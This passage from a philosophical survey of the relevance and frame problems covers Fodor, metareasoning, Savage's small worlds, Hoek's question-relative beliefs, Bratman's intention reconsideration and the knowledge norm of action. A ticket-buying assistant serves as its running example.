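R1D1 would have failed even with better evidence. Dennett imagines it having the right probability for every effect of pulling the wagon, including 0.7864 that the wheels will make an audible noise and 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon. It would still have to find the probability about the bomb among all the others. Dennett concludes that a robot needs to be a system that "genuinely ignores most of what it knows". R2D1 examines every implication before setting it aside, so it doesn't truly ignore any of them.

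The relevance problem is how to find what bears on a task. It differs from the problem McCarthy and Hayes described, which was how to write down what an action leaves unchanged. The philosopher Clark Glymour stated the relevance problem in 1987: given an enormous amount of stuff and a task that needs some of it, "what is the relevant stuff for the task?" *Knowledge in real-world contexts* (Rich, 2023) applies this question to decisions, where the stuff is everything the agent knows and the task is to choose.

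### Fodor and the holism of belief

The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought the relevance problem might defeat any computational theory of human reasoning. *Fodor's Challenge to the Classical Computational Theory of Mind* (Ludwig and Schneider, 2008) separates two of his claims about belief.

One claim is that belief is isotropic, meaning that any belief may turn out to be relevant to any other. Samuels gives a well-known example in *Classical computationalism and the many problems of cognitive relevance* (2010). The price of tea in China seems irrelevant to whether his brother's baby in England will cry on Saturday morning. But suppose the brother has money in Chinese tea, reads the business section every Saturday morning, and tends to fly into a rage at bad financial news. Then a fall in the price makes the baby more likely to cry.

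Fodor also claimed that some properties of a belief depend on the whole set of beliefs it belongs to. For example, the thought that there will be no wind tomorrow complicates a plan to sail to Chicago, but not a plan to drive there. According to Fodor, a classical computer responds only to the form of its symbols, and the form of this thought is the same in both plans. He concluded that such a computer could not capture how much the thought complicates each plan.

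Ludwig and Schneider reply that the same contribution can have different results in different settings. In an example they borrow, which Fodor himself discusses, a three-word sentence always adds three words to a text, but it makes an odd total even and an even total odd. Similarly, the client's request favours the flexible ticket if fixed tickets cannot be changed, but makes no difference if the railway exchanges them free of charge. A program can work out the request's effect by combining it with the railway's rules, without changing the request itself.

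Ludwig and Schneider think isotropy raises the harder question of how people find relevant facts in good time, when a machine seems to have to check nearly every item in its database to find them. They regard this as an empirical puzzle about computing time, and see no reason in principle that it can't be solved.

### The intractability argument

A task is intractable, in the sense that matters here, if it would take more computation than any real agent could manage. The case for thinking that the search for relevant facts is intractable has four premises:

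1. Any fact that an agent knows may bear on its choice, alone or in combination with others.
2. Checking whether a fact or a combination of facts bears on the choice has a cost.
3. A set of n facts has 2ⁿ subsets, so an agent that knows many facts cannot check every combination.
4. An agent that checks only some combinations has to decide which, and any fact may bear on that decision too.

An assistant that knows hundreds of facts can't check every combination of them for relevance. Twenty facts have more than a million subsets, and 300 have more subsets than there are atoms in the observable universe. Even checking only pairs would take nearly 16 years for an assistant that knew a million facts and spent a thousandth of a second on each pair.

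But Samuels's example shows only that some set of background beliefs would make a fact as remote as the price of tea relevant. It doesn't show that every fact is relevant given the beliefs an agent actually has. Without the brother's investment, his newspaper or his temper, the price of tea has no bearing on the baby. These connections can also guide the search. An agent could start with the baby and ask what makes it cry, then what makes the brother shout, and reach the price of tea in a few steps without considering the price of coffee. This only works if the agent has stored the connections in a form it can follow. It will still miss any fact whose connection to the baby it has never learned.

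An agent also doesn't have to examine every fact to find one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that a web search engine can find the pages that mention both "banana" and "mandolin" among several billion in a fraction of a second, because it built an index in advance. The difficulty is knowing to look up bananas and mandolins. An assistant that searches its inbox for "meeting" will probably find the client's request, but it would miss a message in which the client mentions going into hospital that week. A search that compares meanings might find that message, but only if the assistant thought to ask about the client's availability.

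The number of subsets matters most when facts have no structure that an agent can exploit. The case of the two laws has such structure. Neither law reversed the choice by itself, but each cut option A's expected advantage over option B from 1.00 to 0.11. An agent that noticed this drop after considering the first law would keep that law in mind, and would then find that adding the second reverses the choice.

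An agent can't always find the relevant facts by checking them one at a time. Suppose you bet on whether two fair coins landed the same way up. Learning how one coin landed doesn't help you, but learning how both landed tells you whether you won. An agent that discarded every fact that was useless on its own would discard both results. To avoid this, it would have to search through combinations of facts, and with enough facts there are too many combinations to search. But problems that are this hard in the worst case can still have good solutions in practice. Delivery companies find good routes every day, even though finding the shortest route through a large number of cities is also hard in the worst case.

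No agent can be guaranteed to have found every relevant fact. Rich observes that we can sometimes show that a particular fact would change a choice, but we can't show that no such fact remains. In one of her examples, two friends, Esther and Frana, choose an afternoon's activity by considering the weather and the appeal of films and picnics. They overlook their obligations for a friend's birthday party, and nothing about the weather or the films would have revealed the omission.

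### Heuristics and organised memory

A heuristic is a rule of thumb that usually gives a good enough answer with little effort. An assistant might, for example, read only messages from the last month, or only those from people who will be at the meeting. People manage with limited time and make mistakes, which suggests that they rely on heuristics too.

Fodor objected that this leaves the main question unanswered, because someone still has to explain which facts the heuristic leads the agent to consider. He also thought that an agent would need to decide which heuristic to use, and then how to decide that, and so on. This regress seems avoidable, because a few cues can trigger a heuristic automatically, before the agent deliberates about which one to use. The word "refund", for example, might trigger a check of the ticket's conditions. A cue will sometimes trigger the wrong heuristic, but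 that only matters to the argument if the agent has to be right every time.

Fodor's question about the boundary is harder. The philosopher Sheldon Chow argued in 2013 that heuristics can explain how an agent limits the facts it considers, but not why those facts are so often relevant. When a computer program uses a successful heuristic, the programmers have usually worked out in advance which information matters for the task. Chow argues that people never fully solve this problem and seldom try to. Outside science, philosophy and other high-stakes reasoning, they don't check whether they have missed anything. He attributes their everyday success to a highly organised cognitive architecture that steers them towards facts likely to matter.

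In the ticket case, whether the assistant finds the client's request would depend largely on how it organises its records. If it links the request to the meeting and the meeting to the trip, planning the trip will lead it to the request. If it files the request with the client's invoices, it may buy the ticket without seeing the request.

Dennett discusses an earlier proposal of this kind by Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank, in which an agent stores stereotypes of common situations. A stereotype for buying tickets might direct the agent's attention to the fare, the date and whether the date is firm. Dennett accepts that such systems can do well while events follow the stereotype. When events depart from it, the systems typically can't recover, and a designer has to add a provision for the new case. People also rely on stereotypes, but they can fall back on a deeper understanding of the situation.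 Chow's account therefore has to explain how memory becomes well organised and how an agent copes when the organisation is wrong.

### Metareasoning

Even an agent with a well-organised memory has to decide when to stop searching it. Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem". In *Do the Right Thing* (1991), the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed treating a computation as an action, worth taking only if its expected benefit outweighs the time and other resources it uses. Reasoning about how to reason in this way is called metareasoning. *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, Liu's (1999) summary of part of the book, lists two cases in which an agent should not compute: when the time needed outweighs the gain, and when the result cannot make a difference. Both cases apply to R1D1's proof about the colour of the walls.

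We can write the net value of a computation as:

Net value = expected utility of choosing after the computation − expected utility of choosing now − cost of the computation

The value of a computation resembles the value of information, but a computation can simply retrieve or combine what the agent has already stored. Suppose the assistant's records include the inbox, and it has not yet looked there for a request from the client. Looking would save an expected 6.6 on the ticket. If the time spent searching is worth 1, the search has a net value of 5.6 and the assistant should do it. If that time is worth 10, the assistant should buy the fixed ticket without looking.

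The assistant can use the same reasoning to decide when to stop searching. Once it has read the request, the probability of a move is 0.7, and knowing for certain whether the meeting will move would be worth 9. No further evidence about the move can be worth more than that, so the assistant should not spend more than 9 looking for it, however many unread messages are left.

This limit assumes that the assistant's table of costs is right. One of the unread messages might announce a rail strike, or contain the employer's ban on flexible tickets. Neither is evidence about whether the meeting will move, so the limit of 9 doesn't apply to them. Metareasoning helps more with deciding when to stop searching than where to search, because the assistant can't estimate the value of looking for such messages without some idea that they might exist.

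Estimating the value of a computation also takes computation, so an agent that did it perfectly would face the regress again. Researchers have settled for estimates that take little computation. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* describes earlier work that limited the computation by learning in advance or by exploiting the structure of the problem. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* defines a similar quantity, the expected value of computation, and discusses its use in a high-stakes medical domain, where a system must control how much effort it puts into a problem before acting.

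### Do language models have the relevance problem?

Philosophers mostly posed the relevance problem for systems that store their knowledge as explicit sentences, as Dennett's robots seem to. A language model stores what it learned in training across its parameters, and does not go through a list of facts to produce an answer. It may still face the problem, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry cites arguments that the problem arises for neural networks. But the entry also gives some support to the view that language models avoid it, because it traces much of the problem's philosophical significance to the assumption that thinking is computation over explicit representations.

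Language models can relate facts without a programmer's list of what is relevant. Most of them compare each piece of text in the working context with the pieces before it, and training determines how much each comparison affects the output. In most of the training text, people mention what mattered to them and leave out the rest. If the fares, the date and the client's request are all in the context, a model may connect them because it has learned from many similar cases. This is closer to Chow's organised memory than to R2D1's list, and training partly explains where the organisation comes from.

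Whether it amounts to a solution depends partly on why the models succeed at complex tasks. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) surveys the wider dispute over whether that success comes from human-like capacities or shallow pattern matching. A model that relied on familiar patterns might warn R1 about the bomb, because Dennett's story is famous, but miss an unfamiliar connection of the same kind.

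*Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) tests 13 models, without worked examples, on a version of the frame problem written in ordinary language. A test like this can show whether a model picks out what matters in the situation described. However, whoever writes the description has already done a large part of the work of finding the relevant facts, by leaving out nearly everything else that a real agent would know.

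A model working as an agent faces Glymour's question of which facts are relevant to its task. An assistant with millions of stored messages, for example, can't fit them all into its context, so it needs some way to choose which ones to load. The knowledge in its parameters can also be hard to find. Elhelo and colleagues found that facts a model learns on one task often don't surface on another.

A model can also misunderstand its task. Larson, in *Premises, Problems, and the Conversational Blind Spot of Language Models*, complains that models often reason correctly about the wrong question. A user may want to know what follows from a claim, and the model discusses whether to believe it. Larson draws on his own conversations, which can't establish how common this is. Relevance depends on the task, so an agent that makes this mistake may search efficiently but for the wrong facts. When a robot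 takes a cup from a cupboard to make tea, the relevant fact is that it can now fill the cup, but if it is cleaning the cupboard, the relevant fact is that the surface under the cup is now uncovered.

These are reasons to doubt how reliably language models find relevant facts, but Fodor claimed that the problem is a fundamental barrier to explaining such reasoning computationally. Language models are computational systems, and they often bring up relevant facts that nobody has pointed out to them. Their success doesn't explain how people find relevant facts, and a model may still overlook the one message that matters. But it is strong evidence against the intractability argument, which would rule out even imperfect success.

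## Small worlds, questions and plans as limits on deliberation

Even if the intractability argument fails, an agent can avoid a good deal of searching by narrowing the choice before it weighs anything. In the decision table for the tickets, the agent can use fewer columns by ignoring some differences between ways the world might be, use fewer rows by considering only some of its options, or fill in the cells from only part of what it knows. The statistician Leonard Savage's account of small worlds deals with the columns, and the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of planning deals with the rows. A more recent theory by the philosopher Daniel Hoek deals with which beliefs the agent uses to fill in the cells.

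### Small worlds

*A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory* (Gaifman and Liu 2018) discusses an example from Savage, who published his version of expected utility theory in 1954. A cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, throw it away, or break it into a saucer first to check. There are only two possible states, since the sixth egg is either good or rotten. Thomason points out that an example like this already includes a solution to the small-worlds problem, because whoever set it up has already decided that nothing else about the kitchen matters.

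Taken literally, the theory requires much more. Modica (1991), in *Neo-Bayesian Decision Making with Subjective Models*, quotes Savage's definition of a state as a description that leaves out no relevant aspect of the world. On an extreme version of this ideal, a person makes a single decision, once and for all, about how to live. Savage called the setting of that decision the grand world. He did not think anyone could reason this way, and wrote that it was "utterly beyond our power to plan a picnic" on such a principle.

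People instead work with a small world, which groups a vast number of states into a few. *Making decisions in large worlds* explains the difference with two proverbs that Savage quoted. You can always look before you leap in a small world, but a large world has some bridges you can't cross until you come to them.

#### Savage's condition

Grouping states is safe only if it doesn't distort the choice. Savage hoped that everyday decisions would "recapitulate in microcosm" the grand one. Kim (2012), in *The Context-Sensitivity of Rationality and Knowledge*, makes this hope a test. An agent refines a small world by asking a further question, which splits some of the states and may also turn an outcome into something less certain. In Kim's example, Carl can spend a small inheritance on a trip to the Maldives or invest it in the hope of affording a trip to Everest. At first he treats the Everest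 trip as an outcome. Once he asks about the weather, the trip becomes more like an act, since he will reach the summit only if the weather is good.

In plain form, the condition is:

A small world is adequate ⇔ the agent's preference between any two acts stays the same however finely it refines the states and outcomes

Kim calls this weak refinement stability. A stronger version also requires that the probability of each coarse state equal the total probability of the finer states within it, and that the utility of each coarse outcome equal the expected utility of whatever replaces it.

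The ticket case shows the difference. After the client's request, the probability that the meeting moves is 0.7, and the expected costs are 123 for the fixed ticket and 90 for the flexible one. Now suppose half of the meetings that move become video calls, which require no ticket.

| | Stays (0.30) | Moves to another day (0.35) | Becomes a video call (0.35) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
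| Fixed ticket | 60 | 150 | 60 | 91.50 |
| Flexible ticket | 90 | 90 | 0 | 58.50 |

Both expected costs fall by 31.50, so the flexible ticket is still cheaper by 33. The original table led to the right choice, although it overstated the trip's likely cost.

A different refinement reverses the choice. Suppose, leaving the video calls aside, that the client has promised to pay for any ticket wasted by a change of date, and keeps such promises nine times in ten. If the meeting moves and the client pays, the fixed ticket costs the user 90 in total instead of 150. Its expected cost is then (0.30 × 60) + (0.63 × 90) + (0.07 × 150) = 85.20, which is less than 90. An assistant that used the two-column table would buy the wrong ticket and could not detect the mistake from the table, which is how small worlds typically fail.

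#### Why an agent cannot check the condition

The condition covers every possible refinement, including the grand world. An agent can test a few refinements, but the next one might still reverse its choice. To rule this out directly, the agent would have to compare its options in the grand world, but it adopted a small world because it couldn't do that. According to Modica, Savage found his own solution unsatisfactory because it seemed "incapable of verification without taking the grand world much too seriously".

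Kim argues that people have no preferences between complete descriptions of the world, because nobody can grasp such a description. Asking for these preferences is like asking which of two sounds is more pleasant when both are too high to hear. Without them, a calculation has no standard of better and worse to use, so more time or computing power would not solve the problem. Chess is different because it has a best strategy, even if nobody can calculate it.

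Kim also thinks that no small world a person can grasp would pass the stronger test. Carl could always consider other things, such as the stock market, future money troubles or the effects of frostbite. Any of these might change his probabilities, remind him of something he values or alter how he trades one value against another. This argument is persuasive about the numbers but less so about the choice, because it shows only that a further question might always change Carl's preferences. The video calls changed both expected costs without affecting which ticket was better, and an assistant that only has to buy a ticket can tolerate such changes.

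#### Preferences that depend on the context

Kim concludes that rationality can require only that the attitudes a person treats as relevant to a decision are coherent and stable, not that all of the person's beliefs and desires fit together in a single ranking. Which attitudes are relevant depends on the goal the person has adopted, so rational preferences may vary from one deliberation to another. If Carl wants an adventure, a trip to Everest that ends below the summit may be well worth having, but if he wants an achievement, he may prefer the Maldives to that trip, and neither preference has to be a mistake about what he "really" wants.

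This gives an agent some freedom in framing a choice, and the agent can abuse that freedom. For example, an assistant could justify almost any purchase by picking a suitable goal afterwards. Kim therefore accepts that a theory of rational choice must also explain what justifies using a particular small world, which many presentations of decision theory leave to the decision maker.

Modica instead lets the agent doubt its own table. In the two-column table, the flexible ticket costs 90 whatever happens, so on the standard theory buying it is equivalent to a certain cost of 90. Modica's agent need not accept this equivalence, because it suspects that it has left something out. A number between 0 and 1 reflects how far it trusts the table. The less it trusts the table, the closer it moves its valuation of an apparently certain result, good or bad, towards a neutral level. The agent can thus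 allow for having missed something, but it still can't tell what.

### Beliefs as answers to questions

The columns of a decision table are also the possible answers to a question. In the ticket example, the question is whether the meeting will move. Hoek (2022), in *Questions in Action*, uses this to explain how someone can have information and still not use it.

On the classical view, which Hoek traces to Frank Ramsey, a person who believes something is disposed to act on it in general. Hoek illustrates a problem for this view with a traveller called Tom, whom a sphinx offers to make rich if he can name an English word that ends in "mt". Tom thinks hard but gives up. That night he writes home that he never dreamt sphinxes were real, and spells "dreamt" correctly. His spelling suggests he believed that "dreamt" ends in "mt", but his failure to answer the sphinx suggests he didn't.

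Hoek's answer is that beliefs are answers to particular questions, and that Tom faced a different question each time. The theory needs three definitions:

- A question divides the possible worlds into groups, one for each complete answer.
- A decision raises a question if any complete answer to that question would settle the outcome of every option.
- Given a belief, one option dominates another if it has a better outcome in every world where the belief is true.

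His principle about belief and action is then:

If an agent believes A as an answer to a question Q, then in any decision that raises Q, the agent is disposed to reject every option that another option dominates given A.

The classical principle is the same except that it applies to all decisions, whether or not they raise Q.

When Tom writes his letter, the outcome depends on how "dreamt" is spelled. He has the answer to that question, so he writes the word correctly. His choice of a reply to the sphinx looks like this, with 1 for success and 0 for failure:

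| Reply | Only "dreamt" ends in "mt" | Only "unkempt" does | Only "unkempt" and "prompt" do |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dreamt" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Unkempt" | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "Prompt" | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every world where "dreamt" ends in "mt", the reply "dreamt" succeeds and "I don't know" fails. The classical principle therefore predicts that anyone who can spell the word will solve the sphinx's riddle. But the columns of this table represent answers to the question of which English words end in "mt". Knowing how to spell "dreamt" doesn't settle that question, because it leaves open whether "prompt" would also succeed. So the riddle doesn't raise the question of how to spell "dreamt", and Hoek's principle doesn't predict that Tom will use his answer to that question.

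An assistant could fail in the same way. It might store the client's request as an answer to "What does this email ask for?" and use it to write a polite reply saying that the request has been noted. When it then buys a ticket, it has to consider whether the meeting will move. If its only answer to that question is that one meeting in five moves, it will buy the fixed ticket even though it has just acknowledged the request.

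#### How reasoning connects questions

On Hoek's theory, an agent who believes something also believes every part of it, but need not believe everything that follows from it. Someone who has a view about today's date also has a view about the month, because the month is part of the date. Other consequences have to be worked out. Hoek describes a criminology student, Mandy, who guesses that Michigan had about 150 murders last year. When somebody mentions Detroit, she remembers that the city alone had more than 200. The example comes from an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick, in which one group of students estimated the number of murders in Detroit and another group estimated the number in Michigan. The median estimates were 200 for the city and 100 for the whole state.

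Mandy corrects herself without new information by considering the two numbers together, as answers to one larger question. This rules out any combination in which the city has more murders than the state. The link tends to last, so if she later hears a higher figure for Detroit, she'll raise her estimate for Michigan too. The assistant could do the same by asking "What has the client asked for, and how likely is the meeting to move?" before it buys anything.

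That remedy requires an agent to think of the right question. In *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions*, Hoek describes three obstacles to doing so. An agent may lack the concepts to ask the question, the question may be too big for it to handle, or it may not realise which question would help. The third obstacle is the relevance problem applied to questions instead of facts.

#### Objections to Hoek's theory

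Hoek wanted to avoid logical omniscience, the unrealistic result that agents believe everything that follows from their beliefs. Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal argue in *Idle Questions* that the problem comes back. Suppose Chip knows the security code on his bank card is 107. Any complete answer to "What is the code?" also settles whether the code is prime. By Hoek's definition, the question of whether it is prime is therefore part of the question of what it is, just as the month is part of the date. So Chip must believe that his code is prime, that it is the 28th prime, and every other mathematical truth about 107, but most people who know their security code don't know such things about it.

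Another of their objections concerns one of Hoek's examples. Juliet finds a note with a phone number on it, but can read only the last four digits, 6300. She recognises the number as Romeo's and goes to see him. When nobody answers the door, she finds a phone booth, dials 212-529 and can't remember the rest. Hoek's explanation is that the note and the phone raise different questions. But Juliet knows how the number starts, which partly answers "What is Romeo's number?" She also has an answer to "Does Romeo's number end in 6300?", which is part of that larger question. Hoek's rules require an agent to combine two such beliefs, so Juliet should be able to finish dialling.

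Kipper and colleagues consider some replies on Hoek's behalf. He could say that Chip believes the code is prime but doesn't believe that the sentence "The code is prime" is true. This is implausible if Chip understands the sentence, and a defender of the classical view could give the same reply. Hoek could also allow impossible worlds, in which the code is 107 but not prime. But then there would be worlds where it is 5 July but not July, so the month would no longer be part of the date. He also can't drop the rule that agents believe the parts of their beliefs, because he derives it from his account of how belief guides action.

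Kipper and colleagues also find the link between belief and action too rigid. Juliet might normally remember the number but forget it when she panics or when loud music distracts her, even though the question is the same. Hoek had argued against making belief so changeable. If Mary eats beans every day because she thinks they keep her healthy, her belief explains what she does only if it guides her reliably. Kipper and colleagues reply that we explain a fire by saying that matches are flammable, even though a match needs oxygen to light. They suggest that beliefs, too, guide action under normal conditions, and that the question an agent faces is only one of the conditions that matter.

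The objections about Chip and Juliet seem right, and they show that Hoek's definitions don't separate what people know from what they have yet to work out. But they don't undermine the observation he started from, since Kipper and colleagues also say that Juliet might be able to give the number when someone asks for it but not when she has to dial it. Their account covers more of these failures than Hoek's, but predicts fewer of them until someone specifies the normal conditions. Hoek's theory at least suggests that the assistant could check whether the question that led it to store a fact is connected to the question it now faces.

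### Plans that rule out options

People also limit their deliberation by making up their minds. Bratman argued in 1987 that intentions are as basic to practical reasoning as beliefs and desires. Cariani explains in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* that an intention commits the agent to doing something, while a desire is one consideration among others. An agent that intends to cook pasta on Saturday has to work out how to get the ingredients, but it can stop thinking about options that don't fit that plan, at least for now.

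Even incomplete plans can limit deliberation. The cook may intend to buy cheese without deciding how many grams, or in what order to put things in the basket. The assistant might first settle that the user will travel by train on Thursday and leave the choice of ticket until later. It then has to compare only train tickets for that day, not flights or hire cars.

Some philosophers object that intentions are just combinations of beliefs and desires. Cariani thinks this matters little to someone building an agent, because intentions can serve a separate function in the design whatever they consist of.

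#### The belief-desire-intention loop

In 1988, Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack turned the theory into a design for an artificial agent. It became known as IRMA, the Intelligent Resource-bounded Machine Architecture, and was an early example of a belief-desire-intention agent. The agent stores its beliefs, its desires, its intentions (organised into plans) and a library of plans that it knows how to carry out. It works in a loop:

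1. The agent updates its beliefs and desires as its situation changes.
2. It looks for ways to achieve what it already intends, using its beliefs and the plan library. New opportunities may suggest other options.
3. A filter removes the options that are incompatible with its existing intentions.
4. An override mechanism checks the incompatible options and restores any that look promising enough.
5. The agent deliberates about the options that remain, for example by comparing their expected utilities.
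6. It adds the option it chooses to its plans as a new intention, carries out whatever is due, and starts again.

The filter saves work, but it can also cause mistakes, because the agent can't choose an option it never considers, however good that option has become. Suppose the assistant decided on the fixed ticket when the probability of a move was 0.2, but has not yet bought it. The flexible ticket is incompatible with that intention, so the filter removes it. If the client's request arrives the next day, the assistant may record it, update the probability to 0.7 and still buy the fixed ticket, because it is no longer comparing tickets.

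The override is meant to prevent this. Restoring an option puts it back among those the agent compares, without committing the agent to choosing it. In this respect, an intention differs from what the philosopher Joseph Raz called an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons at all.

### When to reconsider an intention

Thomason gives an everyday example of reconsidering a plan. A man who strongly dislikes lifts decides to visit his stockbroker in person for the first time. He takes a bus into town, finds the building and learns that the office is on the 22nd floor. He isn't feeling energetic, so he reconsiders. Ignoring the lift would have been foolish, but he would never have got that far if he had reconsidered at every bus stop.

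An override mechanism faces the same trade-off. As Cariani points out, it must take much less computation than deliberation, or the agent might as well deliberate about everything. It also can't predict perfectly what deliberation would conclude, because then the agent would not need to deliberate. Any useful override will therefore sometimes reopen a choice needlessly and sometimes fail to reopen a bad one.

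#### Experiments in Tileworld

Researchers have compared rules for reconsidering in Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent earns points by pushing tiles into holes. New holes keep appearing, so the agent has to decide whether to finish filling its current hole or switch to another. In the version by Pollack and Marc Ringuette, the agent reconsiders when a new hole is worth more than the current one by at least a set margin. This rule takes almost no computation, but it works only when the agent wants as many points as possible. An agent that needs a few more points to reach a target may do better with a small hole nearby.

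David Kinny and Michael Georgeff tested agents that reconsidered at every step, after a fixed number of steps, or only when they had finished what they were doing. Those that waited until they had finished did best when the world changed slowly, because they wasted no time on deliberation, while those that reconsidered at every step did best when it changed very fast. However, these timetables don't depend on what has changed, so an agent may reopen a choice for no reason and then miss a good opportunity between two checks.

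Other researchers have treated the decision to reconsider as a kind of metareasoning. In one version, the agent compares its distance from the hole it is aiming for with a rough estimate of what deliberating again would bring, based only on its average distance from other places on the grid and the number of new holes. Cariani doubts these are good measures of value, since they leave out how many points the new holes are worth. He also thinks comparing two features of the grid hardly amounts to reasoning about reasoning.

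#### Cariani's rule

An obvious general rule would be to reconsider whenever some alternative is sufficiently better overall. But working out how good an option is overall is most of what deliberation does, so such an override would save very little. Cariani proposes that the agent look instead at the separate factors that make an option desirable, which he calls determinants, and only at those it already knows or can estimate almost for free. The agent reconsiders if, for at least one known determinant dᵢ:

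dᵢ(alternative) − dᵢ(current intention) > τᵢ

Here τᵢ is a threshold that can differ between determinants. The agent compares an alternative only with its current answer to the same question. For example, it compares the flexible ticket with the fixed ticket, because both answer "Which ticket should I buy?", but not with the user's choice of hotel.

Suppose one of the assistant's determinants is the chance that the user won't lose the fare, with a threshold of 0.5. For the flexible ticket, this chance is always 1. For the fixed ticket, it is 0.8 before the client's request and 0.3 afterwards. The flexible ticket's advantage therefore rises from 0.2 to 0.7, which crosses the threshold, so the assistant reopens the choice, compares 123 with 90, and changes its mind.

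If the request had raised the probability of a move only to 0.45, the advantage would have been 0.45 and the assistant would not have reopened the choice. The fixed ticket's expected cost would have been 100.50, so the assistant would have lost 10.50 on average by keeping its plan. With a lower threshold, it would have reconsidered in this case, but it would also have reconsidered more often without changing its mind.

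The rule is more general than counting points, and it is clear why it takes less work than deliberation. But much depends on which determinants and thresholds the designer chooses. An assistant that monitored only the price would never reconsider, because the flexible ticket always costs 30 more. One that monitored dozens of factors with low thresholds might reconsider constantly, since most alternatives are better in some respect. Cariani calls for simulations to compare the rule with its rivals.

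Bratman himself thought that people mostly reconsider out of habit, without deliberating about whether to. He judged a decision to stick to a plan by whether it came from a habit that was reasonable to have, given its usual consequences. On this view, an assistant with well-chosen thresholds could miss a saving of 10.50 without being irrational. The thresholds would still be worth adjusting if such losses kept happening.

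### When an excluded fact turns out to matter

All three approaches can lead an assistant to ignore the client's request and buy the fixed ticket, at an expected loss of 33. They differ in what would have to happen for the assistant to recover.

An assistant that relies on a small world has left the request out of its model, so it can calculate perfectly and still be wrong, and recalculating won't help. Someone has to add the missing distinction, and Savage's condition doesn't identify which distinctions to try. The assistant may suspect that one is missing if events keep turning out differently from its predictions. For example, if far more than a fifth of this client's meetings moved, it could ask what set them apart. But this evidence arrives only after several bad purchases, and a rare event may leave no pattern.

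If the assistant has instead stored the request as an answer to some other question, it still has the fact, and a prompt may be enough to make it recall the request, as the mention of Detroit was for Mandy. The failure is therefore easy to repair once somebody suspects it, but also easy to overlook. If the user asks what the client wrote, the assistant will answer correctly, and the user may reasonably assume that it considered the request when it chose the ticket.

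Of these, only the planning agent has a mechanism for reopening a choice. But that mechanism restores options, and it can respond to a fact only if the fact changes something the agent monitors. The request triggers the override because the assistant has already connected it with the chance that the meeting will move. If the client had written only about going into hospital that week, and the assistant had not seen what this meant for the meeting, none of its estimates would have changed and the flexible ticket would have stayed excluded.

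An agent can combine these methods to cover each other's gaps. Before paying for the ticket, the assistant could ask what it has learned since choosing it and whether any of that affects the meeting. This would connect questions it had kept apart, and it might show that the table needs another column. The check is worthwhile even if it seldom finds anything, because it takes little time compared with the trouble an overlooked request can cause.

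## Whether an agent should act only on what it knows

An agent that has found a relevant fact still has to decide whether the fact is well enough established to act on. Suppose an assistant has read a client's email asking to move a meeting. The assistant can reason from the claim that the client asked to move the meeting. It is less clear whether the assistant can also reason from the claim that the meeting will move, which is only 70% likely.

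On the standard picture of rational action, knowledge has no special role here. An agent needs only its utilities and its credences, meaning how confident it is of each possibility. Hawthorne and Stanley argue that this picture leaves out much of how people judge one another's actions. They defend a knowledge norm of action:

Treat p as a reason for acting only if you know p.

This makes knowledge necessary. They also defend a principle that makes it sufficient, though only for p-dependent choices, where the truth of p affects which option is best:

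In a p-dependent choice, it is appropriate to treat p as a reason for acting if and only if you know p.

Rich (2021) places the norm within a broader programme that takes knowledge as a basic concept and includes similar norms for belief and assertion.

### Lotteries, criticism and orders

Suppose you hold one of 10,000 tickets in a lottery with a first prize of $5,000, and someone offers you a cent for it. You reason that you will lose, so you will get nothing if you keep the ticket and a cent if you sell it, so you should sell. This reasoning is absurd, even though you will almost certainly lose. According to Hawthorne and Stanley, it is absurd because you don't know that you will lose.

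Expected utility theory also rules out this sale, because the ticket is worth about 50 cents on average. A better test is a case where the act is right but the reasoning is bad. If someone offers you five dollars for a ticket with an expected return of two dollars, you should sell it, but not on the grounds that it will lose. Similarly, a doctor may be right to perform a risky operation, but should not do so on the grounds that the patient won't die.

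People also criticise each other for acting without knowledge. When Hannah follows a hunch about the way to a restaurant and leads Sarah down the wrong street, Sarah can complain that Hannah didn't know the restaurant was there. A doctor who uses a needle without knowing that it is safe seems negligent, even if the doctor feels confident that it is safe and turns out to be right.

Conditional orders show the same pattern. Suppose a prison guard has orders to shoot a prisoner if and only if the prisoner is trying to escape. We would blame the guard for shooting on a baseless hunch, even if the hunch was right. Similarly, when the user tells the assistant to buy a flexible ticket if the client has asked for a new date, the assistant should find out whether the client has asked.

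Brown (2008), in *Subject-Sensitive Invariantism and the Knowledge Norm for Practical Reasoning*, doubts that these habits of speech support such a general principle. You might defend giving Alison the largest portion of stew by saying that she is training for a marathon. But Sarah might deserve it because she is pregnant, or need it more than Alison because she is starving. So training for a marathon is neither necessary nor sufficient for deserving the largest portion. People also defend actions by citing less than knowledge ("the timetable says there's a train") and criticise them by demanding more ("you weren't certain there'd be a bus"). Brown concludes that the standard varies with context and is often, but not always, knowledge.

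### Knowledge and high stakes

In 2002, Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath proposed a different link between knowledge and action. In its refined form, their principle is that if you know p, you should rank your options exactly as you would if you assumed p was true.

The debate about such principles often focuses on two cases about a bank. On Friday afternoon, a driver wants to deposit a paycheck but sees long queues. She remembers that the bank was open on a Saturday two weeks ago. If it doesn't matter when she deposits the money, she can sensibly come back tomorrow, and we would say she knows the bank will be open. But if she faces an enormous fine for missing a deadline, she should join the queue, and many philosophers would say she doesn't know the bank will be open, even though her evidence is the same.

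Pragmatic encroachment is the influence of practical stakes on whether a person knows something. In *Arguing for shifty epistemology*, Fantl and McGrath (2012) distinguish arguments for it based on pairs of cases from arguments based on general principles. Their own principle gives an argument from general principles. If the driver knew the bank would be open, it would be fine for her to wait. It isn't, so she doesn't know.

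Hawthorne and Stanley accept the conclusion but reject Fantl and McGrath's explanation that the driver lacks knowledge because it would be irrational to wait. They think waiting is irrational because she lacks knowledge.

They also complain that Fantl and McGrath's principle can't explain what is wrong with the five-dollar sale, since selling is the better option whether or not you assume the ticket will lose. And they point to the case of the two laws, where neither law alone reverses the agent's choice but the two together do. On Fantl and McGrath's account, the agent could know that each law is in force and deduce that both are, yet not know the conclusion.

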